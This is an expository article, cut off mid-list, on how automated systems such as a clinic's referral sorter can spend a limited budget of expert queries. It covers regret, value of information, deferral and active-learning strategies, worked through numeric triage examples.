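# Allocating a Limited Budget of Human Expert Queries in AI Decision-Making

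## What problem does a limited budget of expert queries pose?

Automated systems often work alongside people who could make some of the systems' decisions better. A program that sorts medical referrals can pass a letter to a specialist, and a content filter can pass a post to a moderator. The specialist has time to read only a small share of the letters, so someone has to decide which questions to ask the expert and what happens to the cases the expert never sees. An expert query is one request to a human expert for a judgement or a fact. The query budget is the number of queries the system may make, or the total they may cost.

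Expert queries are scarce because answering them can take a lot of time and specialist knowledge. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reviews methods that let a learning algorithm choose its own training data, and gives examples of how demanding labelling can be. Labelling recorded speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and labelling individual speech sounds can take 400 times as long. Marking the genes and diseases in biomedical text often requires a biologist with a PhD. In *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, Foley, Hession and colleagues (2026) write that hospitals typically sort referral letters by hand, a resource-intensive process that adds to waiting lists and may harm patients.

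### A clinic with 1,000 letters

A hypothetical clinic receives 1,000 referral letters a week. A program sorts each letter as urgent or routine, and a specialist can read 100 of them. The clinic assigns a penalty of 10 when the program marks an urgent patient as routine, and a penalty of 1 when the program gives an urgent appointment to someone who could have waited. Correct sorting carries no penalty.

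The standard vocabulary for such problems comes from contextual bandits, a mathematical model of repeated decisions with uncertain payoffs. The *context* $x$ is what the program knows about a case before it decides, here the text of the letter and perhaps the patient's age. The *action* $a$ is urgent or routine. The *reward* $r(x,a)$ is a number for how good the action turned out to be, and since a cost is a negative reward, a missed urgent case has a reward of −10. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to each context. Its *expected reward* is the average over the letters the clinic can expect to receive:

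$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,\pi(x))].$$

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 letters are urgent. A policy that marks every letter routine misses all 100, for a total reward of −1,000 a week and an expected reward of −1 per letter. Marking every letter urgent wastes 900 appointments, for an expected reward of −0.9 per letter. A policy that catches 80 of the urgent letters and wrongly marks 150 routine ones urgent gets −200 for the 20 it misses and −150 for the wasted appointments, so its expected reward is −0.35 per letter.

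The penalties also determine how the program should mark a single letter. If the chance that the patient is urgent is $p$, marking the letter routine has an expected penalty of $10p$, and marking it urgent has an expected penalty of $1-p$. Urgent is the better choice once $p$ exceeds 1/11, about 9%. The program should therefore mark a letter urgent whether $p$ is 30% or 90%, and a more exact estimate would change that decision only if it fell below 9%. So the value of information, the expected gain in reward from deciding after an answer instead of before it, depends on the penalties as well as on how unsure the program is.

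### What an expert can supply

The specialist's most useful answer is often the correct label, such as "urgent" for this patient. The clinic knows the penalty for each mistake, so the label determines the reward of both actions, 0 for urgent and −10 for routine. A rating, such as two out of ten for putting this patient on the routine list, covers only one action.

A comparison gives the order of two actions without the distance between them. A specialist who would rather see a patient urgently may be certain, or may put the chance of urgency at 15%, and the answer is the same either way. Comparisons are easy to collect all the same. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a taxonomy of the signals people give to learning systems, notes that developers have trained reward models on preferences alone. (A reward model is a fitted function that predicts the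 reward of an action in a context.)

The specialist can also take the decision, which is called deferral. With two actions, the program learns no more from the decision than from a comparison, but if the clinic had twenty departments to choose from, a single answer would show that one department is better than the other nineteen. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies this kind of budget, in which each of $k$ queries reveals the best action for that round. Experts cannot always choose the action, though. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (2025) distinguishes experts who recommend an action from experts who can only adjust the reward that the system receives.

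The remaining kind of answer is a missing fact, which differs from the others because it changes the context. If the specialist phones the patient and learns of a month of unexplained weight loss, the program can then base its decision on a letter that includes this fact. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) uses a small constructed example to show why this can beat deferral. The right answer depends on two features together, one computed from vital signs that the program sees and the other from an oral medical history that only the human can collect. Choosing case by case between the program and the human, when each has only one feature, can leave errors that neither could avoid, whereas a model that receives both features gets every case right. Settles describes an older, related idea called active feature acquisition, in which a system pays for further diagnostic tests instead of labels.

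The problem is simpler if the expert is always right, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) assumes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and points out that a wrong answer can still be useful. Its example is a forecaster who tracks day-to-day changes in temperature well but always guesses too high. Subtracting the bias gives a good forecast. Similarly, a specialist who marks too many letters urgent in a predictable way could be useful.

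### Two places to spend the budget

The clinic could have the specialist label 100 old letters from its archive, fit a policy to those labels and then let the policy sort new letters alone. Or it could have the specialist decide 100 of this week's letters while the program decides the other 900. Both options take the same amount of the specialist's time, but the first succeeds if the policy sorts new letters well by itself, and the second succeeds if the specialist and the program together decide this week's letters well.

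Huang, Lennon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Information Sub-Selection for Decision Support*, work with a training budget. Their system learns which pieces of information to show a decision-maker, such as a clinician, and during training it may consult that decision-maker $K$ times about past cases. They say outright that their main concern is the reward once the system is in use, and that regret during training matters less. The fitting measure is *simple regret*, the expected reward lost per decision by the policy finally chosen. Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026), in *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, write it as

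$$R(\hat\pi) = \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[r(x,\pi(x))] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\hat\pi(x))],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that comes out of training. If the best possible policy earned −0.20 per letter and the clinic's policy earned −0.35, the simple regret would be 0.15, or 150 units of cost every week for as long as the policy stays in place. Mistakes made along the way do not appear in the formula. The patients in the archive had their appointments long ago, and a bad guess about one of them hurts nobody.

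A bad guess about this week's post does hurt somebody, so for live decisions researchers add up every loss as it happens. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with the best policy under the same constraints, summed over the decisions taken. Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024), in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, define it for a run of $T$ cases in which asking the human in case $t$ costs $c_t$:

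$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,\pi^*(x_t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,a_t), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \le B.$$

The comparison policy $\pi^*$ must keep to the same budget $B$ as the algorithm. A specialist who read all 1,000 letters would beat any program, but the clinic has no such specialist, and comparing against one would only show the effect of having 1,000 letters read instead of 100. Finding the best way to spend the budget is computationally intractable in general, even for someone who knows every reward and cost in advance. Reid and colleagues therefore compare the algorithm with the best fixed rule that keeps to the budget on average. That rule earns at least as much as the true optimum, so the substitution does not make the algorithm look better than it is.

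Which method is best depends on the measure. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease, where every poor treatment counts because the patients are the people the trial is supposed to help, with a test of face creams, where the firm cares about the cream it ends up selling. They also proved that the two aims conflict, because the lower the regret a method guarantees while it experiments, the higher the lower bound on the simple regret of its final recommendation. Methods with very low regret try the inferior options so rarely that they gather little evidence about them. In the long run, trying every option equally often makes simple regret shrink exponentially with the number of trials, while under a standard low-regret method it shrinks polynomially at best. With few trials, however,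 the low-regret method can still give lower simple regret.

Brunskill and colleagues add a thought experiment in which a system chooses which cases it handles and is scored on those cases. It could pick one easy case, learn the right action for it, and repeat that case forever. Its regret would be tiny, but its policy would be useless on the usual mix of cases. Letting a system choose its cases makes sense only if the final test uses the cases that actually arrive.

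Many live systems do both jobs at once, since a letter the specialist decides today is also a training example for tomorrow.

### A cap or a price

Reid and colleagues fix the total budget $B$, which is known from the start, and once it is used up the program must decide without expert help. Montreuil and colleagues instead charge a fee for each query, so the program should ask only when the answer is expected to reduce the loss by more than the fee.

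A fixed penalty for each query can replace a limit on the number of queries. Suppose the clinic ranks the week's letters by how much it expects to gain from having the specialist read each one, and the hundredth letter has an expected gain of 0.6. If the penalty is just under 0.6, the program will send the specialist those 100 letters and no others, barring ties. With a penalty of 0.2 it might send 300, and with 0.8 it might send 40. The program now maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the number of queries, instead of maximising reward subject to a limit on queries. The penalty $\lambda$ is set so that the expected number of queries matches the budget.

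A price lets the clinic's program judge each letter on arrival, without waiting for the other 999. But a fixed price controls only the average number of letters sent to the specialist. In a bad week 140 letters might clear the bar of 0.6, and the specialist can still read only 100. So a real system also needs a cap on referrals, or a price that changes. Saketos and colleagues derive a changing price for a system that uses a large language model to answer queries and can send doubtful ones to a queue of experts. The price of sending one more query is the cost of the review plus the expected rise in future costs from lengthening the queue, and it becomes infinite when the queue is full. Their deferral rule, which decides which cases go to the expert, only has to compare this price with the expected cost of an error by the model.

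### What the system finds out afterwards

How fast a system can improve depends on the feedback it gets after each decision. Under *full information*, that feedback includes the reward of every action it could have taken. The clinic would have full information if every patient got a thorough examination within days, whichever list they were on, and the program received the results.

Under *bandit feedback* the system sees only the reward of the action it chose. The clinic's simple costs hide the difficulty, because a reward of −1 for an urgent appointment gives away that the patient could have waited. Suppose instead that the clinic scores each case by the patient's health three months later. The score for a patient on the urgent list is then silent about how the same patient would have done on the routine list. Reid and colleagues give an investment example of the contrast. Market data can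 usually show afterwards what a rejected portfolio would have earned, whereas a moderation decision may leave no trace of the alternative. (They use "full information" a little more narrowly, for the case in which the program's own performance is always visible and the human's is visible only when the human decides.)

*Selective feedback* means that the system learns the right answer only for the cases it sends to an expert. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies this setting for classifiers that may decline to answer and call in a more resource-intensive process. Saketos and colleagues build their queue on this setting. In the clinic, the program would learn the reward of both actions for each of the 100 letters the specialist reads, and nothing from the 900 unread letters.

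Under selective feedback, a program's confident mistakes can go uncorrected. Suppose the program estimates a 2% chance of urgency for letters that mention a certain symptom, and the true figure is 20%. It confidently marks all of these letters routine, so it sends none to the specialist and never receives the evidence that would correct its estimate. Under full information, the same mistake would be discovered in the first week or two. A clinic is probably closest to selective feedback in the short run, though hospital records may reveal some of the missed cases months later.

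Lenders face a similar problem, but have no expert to ask. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes banks that learn whether an applicant repays only if they make the loan, whereas the clinic learns the answer by asking an expert.

### Where the question comes from

IEEE's *Multi-armed bandit problem* dates the bandit problem to William Thompson's 1933 work on dividing patients between two treatments. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and others developed sequential analysis, in which a statistician decides after each observation whether to make another. Wald went on to build a general theory of statistical decisions. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the bandit problem as choosing which of two coins with unknown biases to toss, given a fixed number of tosses and a dollar for every head. Robbins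 measured a rule by the money it loses per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs", now called regret. The same paper considers a variant with a fee for each toss, so early work covered both a limit on the number of observations and a price for each one.

Active learning studies this question in machine learning. A human annotator provides labels, and an acquisition strategy picks which example to label next. In an example from Settles, a program learned to tell baseball posts from hockey posts, using stored labels from an existing dataset in place of a human annotator. With 30 labels, it reached 81% accuracy when the strategy chose the posts and 73% when they were chosen at random. But accuracy counts a missed urgent case and a needless appointment as one error each, while the clinic does not treat them as equal. In research on learning to defer, most of it since 2018, the human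 can also make the decision.

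## When is an expert's answer worth asking for?

An expert's answer is worth asking for if it might change the decision and the expected improvement is worth more than the expert's time. If the clinic's program would mark a letter urgent whatever the specialist replied, asking the specialist won't improve the decision, even if the program's prediction about the patient is very uncertain.

Statisticians turned this idea into a calculation around 1960. Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, first published in 1961, developed techniques for applying utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling, including how much evidence to collect before deciding. Ronald Howard published "Information Value Theory" in 1966. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, trace the general problem of choosing observations to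 Howard and, within statistics, to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on experiments.

### Before and after the answer

Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact that determines the reward, here whether the patient is urgent, and let $r(\theta,a)$ be the reward of action $a$ given that fact. A program that decides now must choose one action for all the possibilities, so the best it can expect is $\max_a \mathbb{E}[r(\theta,a)]$. A perfect expert reveals $\theta$ first, and the program can then pick the best action for the true case. The value of a perfect answer is the difference:

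$$\mathrm{VoI}_{\text{perfect}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a r(\theta,a)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[r(\theta,a)].$$

An imperfect expert gives an answer $y$ that only shifts the probabilities. The program works out its best action after each possible answer and weights the results by how likely each answer is:

$$\mathrm{VoI} = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[r(\theta,a)\mid y] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[r(\theta,a)].$$

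If a query has a price, the program subtracts it from the query's value. The system for language models in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it acts without asking.

The value of an expert's answer, before subtracting its price, is never negative, because the program can always ignore the answer. The value is 0 if every possible answer would lead to the same action as not asking. According to the course notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, no answer is worth more than a perfect one.

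### The clinic's most valuable letter

Without an answer, the program's expected penalty on a letter is $\min(10p,\,1-p)$. A specialist who is always right reduces this to 0, so the answer is worth the full amount. It is worth 0.5 at $p=0.5$ but 0.9 at $p=0.09$, even though the program is much less uncertain about the second patient, who is probably routine. The value peaks at $p=1/11$, where the two actions have the same expected penalty.

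Suppose the specialist is right 90% of the time, on urgent and routine cases alike. At $p=0.09$, the answer "urgent" raises the probability that the patient is urgent to 47%, and "routine" lowers it to about 1%. The program marks the letter as the specialist advises, so it gives a routine patient an urgent appointment with probability $0.1\times0.91=0.091$ and misses an urgent patient with probability $0.1\times0.09=0.009$. The expected penalty is $0.091+10\times0.009=0.181$, down from 0.9 without the answer, so the answer is worth about 0.72.

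At $p=0.5$ the same specialist's answer is worth exactly 0, because the program marks the letter urgent whichever answer the specialist gives. An answer of "routine" lowers the probability that the letter is urgent from 50% to 10%, which is still above the threshold of 9.1%. The specialist would have to be right more than 91% of the time for the answer to change the decision. At 95% the answer would be worth 0.225.

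The table compares these values with *information gain*, the expected fall in entropy, which is a standard measure of uncertainty in bits.

| Chance of urgency | Action without an answer | Value of a perfect answer | Value of a 90% accurate answer | Information gain from the 90% accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | routine | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 bits |
| 9% | routine | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.19 bits |
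| 30% | urgent | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.46 bits |
| 50% | urgent | 0.50 | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | urgent | 0.10 | 0 | 0.21 bits |

A program that ranked letters by information gain would send the specialist the 50% letter first, and the answer would not help. Still, querying whatever is most uncertain has been common practice, according to *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012), which calls joint entropy an indirect measure of value.

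*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. When the assistant had to commit to one final answer, two uncertainty-based methods were about as accurate as the paper's value-based method. But with GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant, the uncertainty-based methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

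### When the program misjudges the expert

An answer is guaranteed not to raise the expected penalty only if the program's probabilities are right. Suppose a letter has a 3% chance of being urgent, and the program estimates that the specialist is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%. The program calculates that the answer will cut the expected penalty by 0.17, so it follows the answer. The expected penalty instead rises from 0.30 to 0.51, mostly because the specialist wrongly calls routine patients urgent.

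Dong and colleagues' results suggest that such errors matter in practice. Their system asks a language model for the probabilities and the likely answers, and they tested it on benchmark tasks without live users. In one test, a correct guess of an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.05 points deducted per question, the system scored 5.01, while the best tuned alternative scored 3.65. When the deduction was 0.20, the system scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. A program with accurate probabilities would not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so the system probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found the models' probabilities less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

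### When to interrupt someone

LookOut, a Microsoft prototype from the late 1990s, read a user's incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), describes how it chose between doing nothing, asking the user and going ahead. A text classifier, first trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Leaving aside the option to ask, the program should act once this probability exceeds

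$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{unwanted}}}{C_{\text{unwanted}} + C_{\text{missed}}},$$

where $C_{\text{unwanted}}$ is the cost of acting when the user did not want it and $C_{\text{missed}}$ is the cost of failing to act when the user did. The clinic's costs of 1 and 10 give the familiar 1/11.

Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but less convenient than a wanted one. It therefore tends to be the best choice at middling probabilities, and the single threshold becomes two, with asking between them. In the clinic, if each query adds a loss of 0.6 and the specialist is always right, the program should ask when the chance of urgency is between 6% and 40%. If the specialist is right 90% of the time, the range shrinks to between 7.7% and 15.8%.

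Horvitz also let the harm from unwanted and missed actions vary with the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A missed action does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. Users spent longer on long messages before they were ready for help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. Similarly, interrupting a specialist during a consultation is more disruptive than interrupting one who has a free hour.

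A question is also worth less if the expert will correct a mistake anyway. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore compare asking now with acting now and perhaps receiving a correction. In their tests with a small Llama model, letting the simulated user correct answers reduced the total number of questions and corrections under their method and increased it under every other method. This reasoning applies only where a correction takes little effort and comes in time, which is doubtful for an urgent patient wrongly put on the routine list.

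### Two answers can be worth more, or less, than their sum

So far we have valued each query separately. That works when the answers are unrelated, as when the clinic ranks unrelated letters by value and sends the specialist the top 100.

Valuing answers one at a time stops working when two specialists can read the same letter. Suppose each is right 90% of the time and they make their mistakes independently. For the letter with a 50% chance of not being routine, one answer is worth 0 because it can't change the program's decision. But two answers of "routine" lower that chance to 1.2%, which does change the decision, so the two answers together are worth 0.355.

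On the 9% letter, by contrast, the first answer is worth 0.72 and the second adds only about 0.001. The second answer changes the decision only if the first was "urgent" and the second is "routine". The chance of urgency is then back at 9%, where the two actions are almost equally good, so switching gains very little. Whether the same two specialists are complementary or redundant therefore depends on the letter.

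*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an even cleaner example of complementary answers. Two experts each see one random bit, and the task is to estimate whether the bits differ. Knowing one bit leaves the probability at 50%, so either bit alone has a value of 0. Knowing both settles the question and removes the entire expected squared error of 1/4, so their joint value is 1/4. The paper defines signals as *substitutes* if the value of learning another signal falls as more of the others are known.

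Whether answers are substitutes can depend on the decision as well as on the answers. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) constructs two signals that each contain the full answer to one question and half of the answer to another. The second signal adds nothing to the first if the first question is worth more, but the signals become complements if the other question is worth more. Both patterns turn up in realistic tasks. In a ride-planning problem from *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a limit on journey time mattered only once the other hidden facts were known, while a driver's early finish then lost nearly all its importance.

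### Labels that improve later decisions

An expert's answer can also be worth far more than its effect on the current letter. Suppose the program estimates a 90% chance that 2% of patients with a certain symptom are urgent, and a 10% chance that 20% are. The average is 3.8%, so the program marks these letters routine. A perfect answer about one such letter is worth 0.38 for that patient.

If the answer is "urgent", the program raises its estimate for the next patient with the symptom to 11.5% and starts marking these letters urgent. Averaged over both possible answers, asking saves about 0.01 on each later letter, or about 5 over 500 letters. That is about thirteen times what the answer was worth to the first patient. A training query about an archived letter has value only for later letters, because the archived patient's appointment is long past.

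Judging one label at a time can miss this value entirely. If the program had started with a 5% chance of the higher rate instead of 10%, one urgent case would raise its estimate to only 8.2%. It would still mark the letters routine, so a single label would have no training value. Two urgent cases would raise the estimate to 17% and change the policy.

### The cost of looking ahead

To value a query properly, the program has to consider what it would ask next. Let $J(D,k)$ be the best expected reward when the program has seen the answers $D$ and has $k$ queries left. Leaving out query prices, Krause and Guestrin's recursion becomes

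$$J(D,k) = \max\Big\{J(D,0),\; \max_q \sum_y P(y\mid D)\, J\big(D\cup\{(q,y)\},\,k-1\big)\Big\},$$

where $J(D,0)$ is the reward from deciding at once. The program either stops or picks the best next query, assuming that it will also choose well after each possible answer.

On the 50% letter, this calculation finds a plan that a one-step rule would always miss. At a price of 0.2 per answer, buying both opinions in advance costs 0.4 and gains only 0.355. But the program needs the second opinion only if the first is "routine", which happens half the time. If it waits for the first opinion before deciding whether to buy the second, the expected cost falls to 0.3, for a net gain of 0.055.

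Planning more queries ahead quickly becomes impractical. With 1,000 letters and two possible answers to each, the program must consider 2,000 outcomes for one query, about 4 million sequences for two and 8 billion for three. If the answers train a model, it may also have to refit the model for each outcome. The decision-focused method in *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues, 2021) refits a model for every candidate and every sampled answer, even for a single query.

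A better algorithm cannot remove this difficulty in general. Krause and Guestrin proved that computing the value of a set of observations is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. This is true even for naive Bayes models, which are among the simplest in common use. For somewhat more general models, choosing the best set is even harder.

Most systems, including those of Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, therefore look one step ahead. This shortcut has no general guarantee, and *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) constructs problems on which it does much worse than the best plan, whether the program maximises value of information or information gain.

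Exact planning is feasible in special cases. When the unknowns form a chain, like words in a sentence where each depends directly only on its neighbours, Krause and Guestrin's algorithm finds the best set of queries in a number of steps proportional to the budget times the cube of the chain's length. They tested it by locating the boundaries of certain DNA regions, with a gene database supplying the reference answers. After six queries, the classification error was 25% lower than with the one-step method. Planning ahead does not always help this much. When they chose times of day for temperature readings, the one-step and optimal selections were almost identical once the number of readings was large.

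## Which cases should experts label to train a decision policy?

A label is most useful for training if it changes what the policy does with many later cases. Calculating that effect exactly is usually impractical, so researchers rank cases by simpler scores. A program fits a model to the existing labels, scores the unlabelled cases, sends the highest-scoring one to the expert to label, and refits the model. Acquisition strategies differ mainly in how they compute the score.

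Suppose the clinic's program is choosing among three archived letters, one each about dizziness, chest pain and back pain. For each symptom, it has two equally plausible estimates of how often patients are urgent. Learning about one symptom doesn't change its estimates for the others.

| Letter | Plausible rates of urgency | Average | Entropy of the average | Information gain from a label | Saving per later letter if the true rate were known |
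|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dizziness | 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Chest pain | 30% and 90% | 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.30 bits | 0 |
| Back pain | 2% and 16% | 9% | 0.44 bits | 0.05 bits | 0.38 |

The program would mark chest-pain letters urgent under either estimate, even though the two estimates are far apart. The estimates for back pain fall on opposite sides of the clinic's 9.1% threshold. The program currently marks back-pain letters routine, at an expected penalty of 0.90 each, and knowing the true rate would cut that penalty to 0.52 on average. So the back-pain letter is the one to send to the expert, though several popular strategies would not pick it.

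### Random choice and uncertainty sampling

Random sampling gives every archived letter the same chance of being picked. It needs no model and almost no computation, and the labelled letters resemble the whole archive, apart from sampling error. But most of the labels may be uninformative. About 90 of 100 random letters would be routine, and a symptom that appears in 1% of letters would turn up about once.

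Uncertainty sampling picks the case with the highest predictive entropy,

$$H(y\mid x) = -\sum_c P(y=c\mid x)\log P(y=c\mid x),$$

where $c$ runs over the possible labels. This takes one prediction per candidate, so it is nearly as cheap as random choice. It assumes that a label can remove the uncertainty. That assumption fails for dizziness, which has the highest entropy of the three. The program already knows that half of these patients are urgent, and another label would leave it exactly as unsure about the next one.

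### Disagreement among plausible models

Query by committee can avoid this problem by keeping several models that fit the labels so far and asking experts to label the cases on which the models' predictions differ. It skips dizziness, on which the models agree, but selects chest pain over back pain because the models' estimates differ more for chest pain.

Choosing cases this way also distorts the training data. The labelled letters contain too many odd cases, and a model fitted to them may do badly on the usual mix. Alina Beygelzimer, Sanjoy Dasgupta and John Langford addressed this in 2009 with importance-weighted active learning, which processes the letters one at a time:

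1. Keep every model whose weighted loss on the labels so far is close to the lowest, within a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates.
2. For the next letter, find the largest difference in loss between any two of these models under any possible label. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this difference is the probability $q$ of asking.
3. Ask the expert with probability $q$.
4. If the expert answers, count the letter as $1/q$ letters when fitting the models.

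The factor $1/q$ is an importance weight, which corrects an average when some data points were more likely to be picked than others. A letter with a 14% chance of being picked counts as about seven letters when it is picked, so on average it counts once. Each model's weighted loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of its loss on the whole archive.

The choice of loss strongly affects which cases the program asks about. If the loss is the distance between the predicted probability and the label, the program asks about chest pain with probability 60% and about back pain with probability 14%. If the loss is the clinic's penalty divided by 10, the program never asks about chest pain, because all the plausible models lead to the same action. It always asks about back pain, because the models lead to different actions and missing an urgent patient incurs the full penalty.

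The method can be hard to use when the set of possible models is large, because it requires finding the two models that differ most. A few labels with large weights can also dominate the fit, which makes the result noisy.

### Expected information gain

Information gain measures how much a label should reduce uncertainty about the model itself. With $M$ equally plausible models that give the predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$, it is

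$$I(x) = H\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m} p_m\Big) - \frac1M\sum_{m} H(p_m).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label, and the second is the part that would remain even if the right model were known. For dizziness the two terms are equal, so the gain is 0. This formula needs $M$ predictions per candidate but no refitting. In *SEL-BALD*, Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky get their plausible models by randomly switching off parts of a neural network, and they use 40 samples in each calculation.

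For a Gaussian process, a flexible regression model that attaches a variance to each prediction, the gain has a closed form. Filstroff and colleagues give it as $\tfrac12\log(1+\sigma_x^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma_x^2$ is the model's variance for the average outcome at $x$ and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of a single observation. If the noise is the same everywhere, the strategy picks the case with the largest $\sigma_x^2$.

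In the clinic example, choosing labels by information gain selects the chest-pain letter, even though its label changes no decision. That choice would be right if the symptoms were linked, so that the higher rate for chest pain always went with the higher rate for back pain. One label on the chest-pain letter would then save an expected 0.23 on each later back-pain letter. A label on the back-pain letter itself would save only 0.05, because urgent back-pain cases are rare under both estimates and one label does little to show which estimate is correct.

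### Thompson sampling with a bootstrap

Thompson sampling draws one model at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if that model were true. In its basic form, it picks a case at random and tries the action that would be best under the drawn model. It still occasionally tries an action that is probably inferior, but less often as the evidence against that action grows.

This doesn't help the clinic, because the specialist's label reveals the reward of both actions. It helps when each answer covers only one option, as in Huang and colleagues' system, which learns what information to show a decision-maker such as a clinician. The archive already contains the correct diagnoses, so the queries are used to find out what the clinician decides when shown a particular selection of the facts.

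Drawing from the exact distribution over models is slow for large problems, so Huang and colleagues use the bootstrap, a statistical method that measures uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Collect some initial answers by picking cases and selections of facts at random.
2. Create $C$ new datasets by sampling from the answers with replacement, and fit a regression model of the reward to each.
3. Pick one of the $C$ models at random to serve as the draw. Average all of them to get the program's best current estimate.
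4. Pick a case at random.
5. Find the selection of facts that the drawn model rates highest for this case, and show it to the decision-maker.
6. Record the decision and its reward, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A variant changes step 4 so that the program also chooses the case. It takes a random batch of cases and finds the best selection for each under the average model, $\bar b_i$, and under the drawn model, $\tilde f$. It then asks about the case where the drawn model predicts the greatest improvement:

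$$i^* = \arg\max_i\Big[\max_b \tilde f(x_i,b) - \tilde f(x_i,\bar b_i)\Big].$$

The same score works well on the clinic's three letters. The average estimate for back pain is 9%, so "routine" is the better action. If the program draws a rate of 16%, "urgent" is better by 0.76, so the program picks the back-pain letter. If it draws 2%, all three letters score 0 and the choice is arbitrary. The dizziness and chest-pain letters never score above 0.

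Huang and colleagues tested their methods in 17 environments, with 500 random queries to start and a total budget of 8,000. They simulated every decision-maker. One simulated expert became less confident the more facts it received, another leaned towards positive diagnoses, and in some tests a Llama language model made the decisions. Eighteen facts allow more than 260,000 possible selections, so the program searched a random 5,000 of them for each case.

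The experiments used a simpler version of the algorithm described above. The ensemble contained only two regression models, both trained on all the answers instead of on resampled datasets. Models trained on the same data can differ only through randomness in the fitting, so their disagreement is a poor measure of the program's uncertainty.

Combining Thompson sampling with a reward estimator that models the decision-maker separately earned the best rewards. With the overloaded expert, this combination beat the highest reward that the rival method Modiste ever reached, and it did so right after the 500 starting queries. Those queries were random, so the early lead must have come from the reward estimator. This is evidence that making better use of the expert's answers can matter more than choosing which cases to ask about. Using decision trees also saved a lot of time. On a dataset with three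 features, the variant that chooses cases took 2.4 days to make 8,000 queries with a Gaussian process, while the combined method took 4 hours.

### Asking about the decision itself

Medical records show how a patient fared under the treatment the doctor chose, but not how they would have fared under the alternative. If doctors gave one treatment mostly to younger patients, a model has little data for predicting how older patients would respond to it. *Active Learning for Decision-Making from Imbalanced Observational Data* (Sundin et al., 2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, this imbalance raises a lower bound on the probability of choosing the wrong treatment. The paper proposes asking an expert what would have happened to selected past patients under the other treatment.

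Their strategy minimises the *Type S error rate*, the probability of getting the sign of a treatment effect wrong. Let $\hat\tau$ be the predicted difference in outcome between two treatments for a new patient, and $s$ the standard deviation of that prediction. If the prediction is normally distributed, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat\gamma = \Phi\big(-|\hat\tau|/s\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A predicted difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 2 gives an error rate of 16%. A difference of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1 gives 31%, so the choice is less reliable even though the prediction is more precise. For each possible question, the program works through the likely answers, updates its model after each and recalculates $\hat\gamma$ for the new patient. It asks the question with the lowest expected error rate.

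Sundin and colleagues tested this with a simulated, noisy expert. One test used artificial data with 30 past patients and an adverse effect that either happened or did not. The other used the Infant Health and Development Program dataset, which combines real background data on 747 infants with artificial outcomes. The algorithm made a decision for each infant in turn, starting from 100 randomly chosen training examples.

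On the infant data, a single query produced a statistically significant rise in the share of correct decisions. The same was true for two of the three kinds of patient in the artificial data, where ordinary information gain came close after five queries but remained behind. (For this comparison, Sundin and colleagues used a version of their strategy that maximises information about whether the sign is wrong, which did slightly better than minimising the error rate directly.) Uncertainty sampling did poorly in the artificial data because it selected patients whose risk was near 50% instead of patients similar to the one who needed treatment. Information gain did the most to correct the imbalance in the data but still produced worse decisions, so making a single decision well evidently doesn't require correcting the whole dataset.

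The form of the question also mattered. Asking the simulated expert which treatment carried the lower risk worked better than asking what the outcome would have been. The comparison directly gives the order of the two probabilities, while an outcome is only a single random draw.

Filstroff and colleagues extended the approach to more than two actions. Their program calculates the probability $\pi_k$ that action $k$ is the best one for the new patient, and asks the question that should leave the lowest entropy in these probabilities. To score one candidate question, it:

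1. samples a possible answer from its current model;
2. adds that answer to the data and refits the model;
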